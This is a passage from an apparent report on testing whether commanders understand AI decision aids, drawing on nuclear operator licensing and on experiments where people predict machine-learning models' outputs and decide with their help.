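The catalogue came from the experience of people already doing the job. New types of reactor have no such experience to draw on, and neither does a newly bought decision aid. The NRC published a separate catalogue for one new design, the AP1000. Companies may now propose a range of designs under Part 53, a new set of licensing rules. Under the NRC's guidance for these designs, *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), issued that March, the company applying to run the plant builds its own catalogue and exam, and the NRC reviews them.

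The company starts with a job and task analysis that breaks the operators' work into tasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities that each requires. It then decides which of these the exam has to test. One acceptable method is to have experts rate each task by its frequency, difficulty, importance and risk. The company then writes a test plan that matches each item to a way of measuring it, such as a written paper or a simulator. A psychologist, instructional designer or human factors specialist must judge whether each method suits the item, and the company must list any items that no test covers. It must also have a process for updating the list when equipment, procedures or training change.

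An armed force could follow most of these steps for a decision aid without first having years of experience with it. It could start from what a commander has to do with a recommendation, such as spotting when the aid lacks relevant information or judging whether a small change in the situation would alter the ranking. The requirement to list what no test covers would be especially useful, because it would keep people from assuming that a certificate covers more than the exam measured.

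The comparison weakens on two points. The NRC still expects the list to include the theory behind the plant, such as the relevant physics and chemistry, which assumes that such a theory exists. It also expects exams under Part 53 to be smaller than the current ones, because the new plants should depend less on their operators for safety. By the same reasoning, if a commander's approval is the safeguard against a bad recommendation from a decision aid in lethal operations, the commander's understanding needs more testing, even if the aid is usually right.

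At plants still under construction, utilities with an exemption may test candidates using diagrams, photographs and mock-ups instead of a walk through the plant. Candidates must then explain how they expect the equipment to respond to their actions.

### Whether exam scores predict performance on the job

The NRC calls its exams "content-valid", including in the notice that put the current edition of its *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2020) into effect. The term means that the questions cover what the job requires, and the catalogue and the random draw support that claim well. It does not mean that people with higher scores run reactors better, which would take evidence about their later work to show.

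The NRC's plan for the catalogue in the 1980s, *Task HF3*, included studying whether the agency could measure job performance well enough to check the exam's predictions. The NRC marked that part of the plan as resolved in April 1987, when it issued a supplement to the catalogue, and its note on the resolution reports no result from such a study.

The high pass rate would now make it difficult to study whether exam scores predict performance on the job. Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.1% of candidates passed, and the average score on the operator's section was 89.1%. The exam may still be hard, since utilities train candidates at length and may screen them with a practice exam first. Candidates who fail don't run reactors unless they later pass, so researchers can't compare their work with that of candidates who passed. The scores of those who get a licence are too close together to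 be very informative.

The nearest evidence comes from inspections. The 2024 review counted 1,169 inspection findings at reactors from 2021 to 2023, of which the NRC linked 19 to training. It attributed none of the 19 to weak knowledge of reactor theory, thermodynamics or components. This is reassuring about the industry but is weak evidence about the exam, because inspectors do not match problems at a plant to anyone's score. Good procedures and automatic protection would also keep the number low.

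The same review describes an event on 21 December 2022 in which licensed operators got a reactor's behaviour wrong. While starting up the reactor, they withdrew the control rods too far, and the power rose faster than the plant's procedure allowed. The utility blamed poor monitoring of the instruments and a failure to set critical limits beforehand. The NRC connected the event to several statements in the catalogue about starting a reactor, a subject the operators' exam could have covered. They had qualified under an earlier version of the exam, and the review does not give their scores, so we can't tell from this event whether higher scores would have made the mistake less likely.

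## Students predicting a text classifier and an income classifier

Reactor operators take their exam after long training on a documented plant, but the students Hase and Bansal tested had only minutes to get to know two machine-learning models. The models had learned their behaviour from data, so the students had no manual and could only look at examples. The study tested whether explanations of a model help people predict it, and most of the explanations did not clearly help. The design has mattered more than that result, because it keeps people from scoring well just by being good at the model's task. Later researchers have built on it. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies its forward test to explanations written by language models.

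### The models and the explanations

One model sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The other took a person's record, with fields such as age and education, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. On cases held back from training, the review model was right 81% of the time and the income model 83%.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They assigned each student at random to one model and one kind of explanation. Ten came back for a second test with a different model and explanation. After dropping two people who failed a screening test and one who rushed, the researchers had 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

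They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The student sees five words or fields with their weights. This is a local linear approximation, so it may be accurate only for inputs close to the original.
- Anchor gives a short rule, such as a word whose presence makes it very likely that the model's output will stay the same.
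- The prototype method uses a model that classifies each input by finding the most similar stored example. The student sees that example and any features that mattered to the match.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends with an input the model classifies the other way.
- The composite explanation combines these four.

LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method work with any model, so an armed force could add them to an aid it had bought. The prototype method requires a model built to use it.

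### What the students did

The forward test had four phases. Students first studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's output. They then put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. Next they studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations. Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the same new inputs again. The effect of the explanations is the difference between the two rounds of predictions.

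In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they repeated the task with the same items, plus an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

A computer edited the inputs by replacing up to about five words in a review with words of similar meaning or use, or by giving one to three fields in an income record new random values. It generated 10,000 versions of each input and picked one at random from those with the output the researchers needed. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so a student who always answered "no change" would score 50%.

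### Four controls

Hase and Bansal said their tests were the first to combine four controls, one of which was to keep the explained items separate from the test items. LIME's total for a review estimates the probability that the model will classify it as positive, so a student who has the total can read the answer from it. In three earlier studies, people predicted the model's outputs for the same items that the explanations described. In Hase and Bansal's tests, students predicted outputs either for new inputs without explanations or for an edited input with an explanation of the original.

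As another control, students first made a baseline round of predictions after seeing examples without explanations. People can learn a lot about a model from examples alone, and without a baseline, researchers would credit the explanations with that learning too.

The students also had to answer every item. If people may skip items, a rule that covers only a few inputs can look excellent, because people answer only when it applies. Letting officers skip exam questions would create a similar problem. However, an officer who recognises that the aid is unpredictable in some situation does know something useful, and a confidence rating with each compulsory answer would record that.

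The remaining control was to balance the items by whether the model was right, and it matters most for a test of commanders.

### Knowing the answer without knowing the model

A student who always knew whether a person earned more than $50,000 could score well without knowing anything about the income model. If she predicted the true answer every time, she would score about 83% on items drawn at random. On a test with equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect answers, she would score 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin.

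The same holds for people who know the truth only some of the time. Let *a* be the share of test items that the model gets right and *t* the probability that a person judges an item correctly. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, answering with a best guess at the truth gives an expected score of

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *t*).

When *a* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any value of *t*, so on a balanced test, skill at the task does not by itself help students predict the classifier's outputs.

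Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of the model's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Half of the model's outputs were therefore positive, so a student who always predicted "positive" would get 50%. The researchers told the students about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

Even with balancing, a person may score well without knowing the model by making the same mistakes it does. One review calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review was positive, but the model labelled it negative. A student who also misread it as negative would have predicted the model correctly by giving her own opinion. This may partly explain why students averaged 71% on the income model before they saw any explanations, since their assumptions about who earns a lot may have matched the model's predictions. When the aim is to judge an explanation,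 the baseline corrects for this because only the improvement counts. An examiner who certifies one officer from a single score has no baseline to subtract, and would need to know how well officers score if they have never seen the aid.

Balancing also changes what a score means. An officer who predicts the aid's output 90% of the time when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong would have a balanced score of 65%. In daily use, with an aid that is right 83% of the time, the same officer would predict about 82% of its outputs. Another officer who predicts 65% of the outputs in both situations would get the same balanced score but be much better at anticipating the aid's mistakes. An examiner would learn more from the two separate scores than from their average.

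### Which explanations helped

The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the students' accuracy. The columns for reviews and incomes cover the same answers as the columns for new and edited inputs, grouped differently.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs (forward) | Edited inputs (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
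| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: the gains from LIME on incomes and from prototypes on edited inputs. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for prototypes. At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons if no explanation had any effect. The gain from LIME is more convincing, but neither result is secure without a repeat.

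The other explanations may have helped too. Most combinations of model and explanation had only three or four tests, and many of the intervals include both a useful gain and a loss. We can fairly conclude that none of the five explanations reliably made these students good at predicting a model, and that a method which helps with one kind of data may not help with another. Giving students the explanations together did not clearly help either.

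### Two reviews

One item that went well began with the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would call this a bad review, but the model labelled it positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Students had to say whether the model would still label the edited version positive.

Students in the LIME and prototype groups got three of six answers right before the explanations and five of six afterwards. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as words that pushed the model towards positive. Their weights and the baseline, a starting value that does not depend on the listed words, added up to 1.04, and a total above about 0.5 means positive. The word that pushed most towards negative was "sucks", with a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a milder complaint, so a student could work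 out that the label would stay the same.

The explanations did not help with another item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events," which the model labelled positive. The computer changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's output switched to negative. Only seven of 13 answers were right after the explanations, and no method improved on its group's earlier accuracy.

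Anchor's rule was that reviews like this one would be positive if they contained "bittersweet," so it no longer applied once the word was removed. LIME listed five words, including the three that the edit replaced, but each had a weight smaller than 0.04, and the baseline was 0.91. A student who removed all five from the sum would still have had 0.91 and predicted positive. This arithmetic was correct for LIME's approximation, but the approximation did not reflect what the model depended on.

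An officer who has an explanation of an aid's ranking could make the same mistake. The explanation might correctly list the factors that counted most in the town bridge's ranking without showing which change would put the ford first.

### Objections to the design

Some students told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned once the examples were gone. A low score on the forward test may reflect poor memory as well as a poor explanation. Whether that is a flaw in the test depends on the operator's job. A commander in a hurry has to rely on memory, while a staff officer could keep notes on the aid, as reactor operators are allowed to use reference material in their requalification exams.

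The edited inputs were often strange, since no reviewer would write "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defended them because a model will respond to such inputs somehow, and they wanted to test all of its behaviour. That is a reasonable goal for researchers, but an examiner testing whether an officer is ready for the field would do better to make realistic edits to the situation, although an enemy who plants false reports might also produce some odd inputs.

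The models were also small and simple. The income model had two hidden layers of 50 units each, and both models had only two possible outputs. An aid that ranks several plans or writes out its assessment can produce many more outputs that its users don't expect.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected to two other features. First, students saw the true answers while learning. People don't need these to learn what a model does, and seeing them may be misleading. Second, everyone did the round without explanations first, so any improvement could come from practice. This objection applies most to the explanations that seemed to work, because practice would have inflated their gains. The possible practice effect makes the disappointing results more believable, unless tired students did worse in the second round.

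### Later experiments

Colin and colleagues changed the design accordingly. They recruited 1,150 people online, left out the true answers and gave each person only one condition. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images, and did this three times. They could look back at earlier examples while predicting, so they had less to remember. Some also saw heatmaps showing which parts of each studied image had most influenced the model.

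The heatmaps helped with two of the three models. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the second round, people without heatmaps predicted its output correctly 66% of the time, and people with the best heatmaps 86%. Another model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart, and there the best heatmaps raised accuracy from 77% to 89%. But for a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no heatmap improved on examples alone, and accuracy stayed around 60%.

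Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. The location is enough if the background decides the answer, but if a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, people still have to guess which ear shape belongs to which fox. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Similarly, the coloured bands in Baer and colleagues' experiment marked the decisive part of a curve without showing whether to look for a peak or a valley. Even with fully correct bands, average accuracy was only 69%, with one group of people doing very well and another guessing.

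In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to predict the outputs of models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fakes. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, so participants could hardly rely on knowing the right answer to predict the model's. After each guess, they could rewrite the review and see how the model's output changed. Each participant tried about 225 versions on average across training and test. A test item followed every two training items, so that participants had less to remember. None of the explanations clearly improved predictions here either, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 61%.

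Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit a review so that the model became less confident in its answer, without changing what the reviewer said about the stay. This task resembles the counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. One group had trained with a list of the words that the larger of the two models most strongly associated with "genuine" or "fake". In the test, without the list, they reversed the model's answer in 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had trained without explanations. But they were no better at predicting the model's answers, at 56% compared with 57%.

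Those people knew some of what influenced the model but could not work out the combined effect of everything in a review. A test that only asked for predictions would have missed what they had learned. Similarly, an officer might know that the aid will rank the bridge lower if the load limit falls, but not know which plan it will rank first. A commander needs both kinds of knowledge, and a test of one does not measure the other.

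More recent experiments suggest that the best explanation depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of two models, one that rated wines and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. They renamed the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. When the examiner can disguise the subject this way, it is a simpler protection than balancing. People who saw a decision tree predicted the mushroom model correctly 79% of the time, compared with 66% for people who saw a list of weights. For wine, when people had to predict without seeing the explanation, those who had learned from weights did better than those who had learned from a tree, 72% to 64%.

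The participants then had to change one attribute so that the model's output flipped. On wine, people who had learned from weights succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 27% for people who had learned from a tree. The researchers had turned away another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, so the participants were a selected group.

Explanations may also fail to improve prediction when the output is a number. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people studied an AI's house price estimates with one of three kinds of explanation or none. All four groups then predicted the AI's estimates for new houses about equally well, even though one kind of explanation had helped people estimate the true price when they could see the AI's estimate.

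### Feeling that one understands

Operators' own ratings of an aid may not show whether it helps them predict a system's outputs, though asking for ratings would be much easier than testing. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" For the income model, they gave the composite explanation an average of 5.1, the second-highest rating, although it had improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. They gave LIME the highest rating for both models, but it helped with only one of them.

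The researchers then checked whether students predicted the output for an edited input more accurately when they had rated the explanation of the original highly. They found no sign of this. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. A weak link is still possible given these ranges, but they mean that such ratings cannot replace a test.

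Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings carry some information when people see fully correct bands. In that group, various ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most correlations were close to zero. Even in the group with fully correct bands, ratings were uninformative for people who had correctly predicted fewer than 16 of 20 outputs. These are the people an examiner most needs to find, and a questionnaire would not identify them. The subgroups were small, though, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance.

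*Perceived System Predictability* (July 2026), the most recent comparable study found, asked people about prediction itself instead of the quality of explanations. In one experiment, 200 people saw how a system had labelled 20 restaurant reviews, half of them wrongly, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was 0.05, which is close to zero. In a statistical model that also included trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the system were somewhat more accurate, and people who trusted it more were less accurate. The researchers present this as a contrast with Hase and Bansal. But for an examiner who had only an officer's own rating, the raw correlation would be much more relevant.

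More worryingly, when the researchers added randomness to the system, people predicted it less accurately but felt just as able to predict it. Showing the same information as a heatmap instead of a bar chart made people feel more able to predict the system without making them more accurate. The researchers suspect that people did not notice the randomness because they could fall back on their own reading of each sentence. If so, skill at a task can make a system feel predictable. An experienced tactician might feel sure of an aid's next ranking mainly because the right plan seems obvious.

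Being tested can reduce this confidence. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this effect with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default on 16 loan requests, with shading to show how each fact about the borrower had affected the prediction. They felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers tested them. Psychologists call such overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, as when people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it.

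Operators might therefore rate their understanding lower if surveyed after a test than before one. Their ratings would still not show which of them could predict the aid's outputs. Baer and colleagues' participants rated their understanding after 20 test items, and many who had been guessing still said they understood.

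## Diners judging meals with an AI's help

Most people in the experiments so far predicted a model's outputs without having to use the model. A commander has to make decisions after seeing the aid's recommendation, and prediction questions are useful in an exam only if the examiner can learn something about those decisions from the answers. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had one group of people predict an AI's outputs and another group make decisions with its help, using the same 24 meals.

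### The same meals, two tasks

Both groups worked online and looked at photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made its answers wrong for a quarter of the plates.

The AI's answers came with two kinds of explanation. One was a set of four photos of other plates that the AI had treated as similar. The other was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, to which people could apply general rules, such as that bacon is fatty. Everyone who saw explanations got photos for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. An attentive person could sometimes spot the AI's mistake in the explanation. In one case, a plate of churros with chocolate came with photos of sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce.

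The prediction group had 183 people, after the researchers excluded 17 who failed simple attention questions. Participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and chose the answer they thought the AI would give. The researchers revealed the true fat content to test people's mental models of the AI, not their knowledge of nutrition.

The decision group had 102 people after similar exclusions. They judged the plates themselves and did not see the true fat content. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw its recommendation alone, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Every comparison between the two kinds of explanation in the decision task uses only those 65 people.

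### What each group got right

The prediction group was right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. On plates where the AI had misread the food, accuracy fell to 40% with example photos and 41% with ingredient lists, which implies about 72% on the rest. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer about the food would have scored about 75%. If the test had been split evenly between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, as Hase and Bansal's was, the group would have averaged about 56%.

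In the decision group, people without the AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those who saw only its recommendation reached 68%, and those who also saw explanations reached 74%. When the recommendation was correct, people shown example photos were right 78% of the time and those shown ingredient lists were right 81% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of explanation was much larger when the recommendation was wrong.

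| | Predicting, example photos | Predicting, ingredient lists | Deciding, example photos | Deciding, ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this version of the AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who saw example photos overruled the AI's mistakes 15 percentage points more often, but a developer who relied on prediction scores would have concluded that the choice of explanation made no difference. Each person saw about three mistakes with each kind of explanation, so each percentage is based on roughly 195 answers. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, which makes a chance result unlikely.

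Preferences and trust also reversed between the tasks, but this does not entirely discredit the prediction task. The prediction group preferred example photos, which helped people catch mistakes, while the decision group preferred ingredient lists, which left them worse at it. A developer who relied on the prediction group's preference would have picked the better version for catching mistakes, though perhaps by luck.

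The diners' overall accuracy of 74% was also no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. People who saw example photos caught more mistakes but rejected slightly more good advice. These errors are about equally serious for meals, but for a commander, approving a bad strike may be far worse than rejecting a good one. Overall accuracy could therefore hide the more important result.

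Explanations sometimes improve decisions less than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, and much of the increase was on questions the AI got wrong.

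### Attention as the likely cause

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the AI when predicting its output than when making a decision with its help. A prediction question is about the AI, so people have to think about what it has done. In a real decision, their goal is to judge the meal correctly, and they can skip the explanation. People tend to avoid mental effort, even in medical diagnosis, and the prediction group had rated the ingredient lists as slightly harder work than the example photos. The researchers suspect that people in the decision group found the lists too tiring to check and went along with the AI.

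They also ran the decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud as they worked. Eight of the 11 preferred the example photos, nine trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Their preferences resembled those of the prediction group, even though they were making decisions. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them, much as a prediction question does.

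The think-aloud result supports the attention account only indirectly. If people who think aloud had the same preferences as the 65 online participants, eight or more of 11 would choose example photos only about 2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. But graduate students in a laboratory may differ from online workers. The researchers also noticed that many of the 11 agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw example photos, the opposite of the online result. If talking did make them pay more attention, it did not make them better at catching mistakes.

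The tasks also gave people different information. Only the prediction group knew the true fat content. The explanations in the decision task stated the AI's answer, which the prediction task had to hide. People making a decision don't need to predict an output they can already see, but skill at prediction can still help them notice an odd one, as when the officer at the river expects the aid to choose the town bridge and sees it choose the ford.

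If inattention is the problem, changing the procedure may help more than improving the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which final decisions were most accurate when people had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. A commander's staff could adopt that rule without knowing how the aid works.

### Comparing displays and comparing people

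The study's title warns that prediction tasks can mislead, and its evidence supports this for choosing between two displays. A certifying body instead wants to know whether an officer who predicts the aid's outputs well will also decide well with it. Buçinca and colleagues could not have tested this, because no participant did both the prediction task and the decision task.

The invented figures below show why the group averages don't settle this question. They describe two sets of people, equal in size, who take a prediction test and then make decisions with the same AI.

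| | Score on the prediction test | AI's mistakes caught, example photos | AI's mistakes caught, ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at predicting | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Worse at predicting | 53% | 46% | 31% |
| Average of both | 64% | 63% | 48% |

The bottom row matches what Buçinca and colleagues found. In this imaginary population, the prediction test would be an excellent way to choose people, since those who do better on it catch far more mistakes with either display. But the averages would be the same if both groups caught 63% of mistakes with one display and 48% with the other, and then the test would be worthless for certification. The real figures are consistent with both cases.

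### Predicting apartment prices and setting them

The apartment study comes closer, because the same people guessed the model's price and then gave their own. The people shown the two-input formula predicted the model best, but they were no better at correcting its price for the odd apartment. On ordinary apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that they stayed no closer to the model's price than people who saw eight inputs and no formula. Staying closer would have improved their prices, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

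A third experiment tested this using a standard measure called weight of advice. If a person's first estimate is e₁, the model's price is m, and the person's final estimate is e₂, the weight of advice is |e₂ − e₁| / |m − e₁|. It equals 1 when the person adopts the model's price and 0.5 when they move halfway to it. People who saw the simple formula gave the model's advice no more weight than people who saw eight inputs and no formula.

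Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also considered whether predicting the model's price could make people's own estimates worse. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula had correctly predicted an inflated price for the odd apartment, and seeing that number may have pulled their own estimate up. Those without the formula had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their predictions were too low but closer to a sensible price.

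This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula still did harm in a fourth experiment where participants did not guess the model's price, unless a note pointed out the odd layout. But it is still a reason to ask a commander to write down their own choice of plan, rather than a guess at the aid's choice, before seeing what the aid chose.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests another drawback. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's, and those who knew the simple formula gave estimates closer to the model's than others did. The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the formula's values and used them in their own thinking. An officer who studies hard to predict an aid might likewise come to weigh plans as the aid does. The officer would then be less likely to catch the aid's mistakes, especially those that follow from how it weighs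 plans.

All these comparisons are between groups who saw different versions of the model. Each participant in the first two experiments did both tasks, so the same data could also show whether, within one group, people who predicted the model's outputs better set better prices.

### Following the same person through both tasks

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and decisions in the same 42 people, all with work experience. Participants forecast hourly bike rentals with the help of a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model made implausible forecasts, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, forecast new cases without feedback, and then answered questions about the model.

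Their forecasts were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model, even though they missed many questions about the model itself. They were right on 48% of questions about how it responded to things like temperature, where guessing gives 20%, and on 33% of questions about where it made its large errors, where guessing gives 17%. Kruschel and colleagues do not know whether people had learned how the model worked, relied on common sense about cycling, or picked up rules that happened to work.

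These results are preliminary and are averages for the group. A study of 42 people would reliably detect a link between understanding and forecasting only if the link were fairly strong, with a correlation of about 0.4 or more. The questions tested people's knowledge of the model's general tendencies, whereas a forward simulation test would have asked people to predict its output in particular cases.

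*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that people's ability to solve problems alone was distinct from their ability to solve them with an AI. People's scores on theory of mind, the skill of working out what others think and know, predicted how well they did with the AI but not how well they did alone. Participants did not have to predict the AI, but if people use the same skill to anticipate an AI, a prediction test might measure something that a test of tactics would miss.

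Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, had 89 people guess secret words from an AI's one-word hints and then asked them how they thought the AI worked. The half who won more often had more accurate beliefs on some points, though the two halves did not differ significantly on four of the seven questions. For example, the more successful half were less likely to wrongly think that the AI remembered earlier games. Playing ten games instead of five did not make beliefs more accurate. Accurate beliefs may have helped people win, but the survey came after the games, so repeated losses may have led people to form odd ideas about the AI.

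In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues tested players of the strategy game StarCraft II, who could choose when to let an AI help them. That choice is closer to a commander's decision than pricing an apartment is. Players' mental models of the AI and their results with it both improved after they studied explanations of it, but neither improved significantly without explanations. The researchers concluded that better mental models led to better teamwork. That is plausible, but both averages can rise even if the players whose mental models improved are not the ones whose results improved.

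People in that study learned when the AI would do well and when it would do badly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines a user's mental model this way, as a function that labels each input "true" if the user trusts the AI to get it right and "false" otherwise. Someone with a perfect mental model of this kind would know exactly when to accept the AI's advice, which forward simulation does not test.

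*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) provides direct evidence that this knowledge of errors improves decisions. In studies with 225 people in three subject areas, participants who were told how well a model performed on particular kinds of cases corrected more of its failures and relied on it more where it was accurate. This suggests that a certifying body may learn more about a candidate's decisions by asking when the aid fails than by asking what it will output.

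### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether people's scores at predicting an AI aid's outputs forecast their decisions with its help, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks, with the same aid but different cases. For each decision, participants would record their own answer, see the aid's recommendation and then give a final answer. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, this two-stage method has become standard in recent work. It shows whether the aid moved a person from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one.

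The first answers also measure each person's skill without the aid, which the analysis has to account for because a good tactician may score well on both tasks. The result would be useful if, among people of equal skill, better predictors rejected more of the aid's bad recommendations without rejecting more of its good ones.

Each person would need to see many bad recommendations. With only three, as in the meals study, a person's score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to rank people. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and nearly 200 for a correlation of 0.2. Both figures assume that the two scores are precise, so in practice it would need more. Half the participants should make their decisions before taking the prediction test, since the test might teach people about the aid or make them more attentive to it.

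Researchers would also have to choose whether to tell participants how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments to see when people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations were associated with gains when people learned the outcomes and with losses when they did not. A commander seldom learns how a rejected plan would have gone, so an experiment with instant feedback might make the aid look easier to master than it would be in the field. The same design would suit soldiers deciding how far to rely on a targeting aid.

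A strong correlation would justify using the test to select people. It would not show that training officers to predict the aid improves their decisions, because predicting the aid and deciding well could both depend on some other trait, such as patience. To show that, researchers would have to train a random half of the participants until they predicted the aid well, then compare the two halves' decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a similar way to judge explanations, by how much giving them to people improves a specified decision. A certifying body could judge prediction training by the same standard.

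## Players predicting the next move of a game-playing AI

The models that the students and diners used gave one answer per case, such as whether a meal was fatty, and the cases were unrelated. An aid that ranks courses of action is more like an AI that plays a strategy game. Such an AI chooses among many actions, several of which may be nearly as good as the best, and each choice changes the situation it faces next.

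The AI in the main experiment below learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. For each available action, it estimates the total points it will get from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate. To predict its move, a person has to judge how many points the AI estimates an action will lead to later, as well as what the action does now. Likewise, an aid might rank the ford above the town bridge because of where the brigade would be two days after crossing.

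### Four ways to draw out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods and discuss four at greatest length. The table shows what each can offer an examiner.

| Method | What the person does | What it reveals | How to score it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the AI will do in a test case, and why | Whether the person's picture of the AI gives right answers in particular cases | Compare the answer with the AI's output, and sort the reasons by content | The person may be right for a wrong reason, and the result depends on which cases the examiner picked |
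| Retrospection | Describes their own reasoning after a task, perhaps with a replay or set questions | What the person noticed and how they used it | Transcribe the account and sort the statements | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
| Diagramming | Draws the system's parts and the links between them | How the person thinks the parts fit together | Break the diagram into single statements and compare them with an expert's | A good diagram may come with poor predictions |
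| Self-explanation | Explains how the AI works, as if teaching it | The general rules the person believes the AI follows | Compare statements with an expert's, or mark against a rubric | Explaining improves understanding, so the test changes what it measures |

Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an expert by breaking down an expert's account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements, such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. The overlap between a user's statements and the expert's suggests how complete the user's mental model is. This method suits cruise control because engineers know how it works. But an expert's account of a learned decision aid may be partly wrong, and users would then score higher for sharing the expert's mistakes.

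People also defend their mistakes with arguments that Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields", which let them keep a simple but misleading picture of a system. A player who expects an AI to protect its friends could dismiss every exception as random behaviour and never revise the theory. Asking for a reason with each prediction gives an examiner a chance to notice this.

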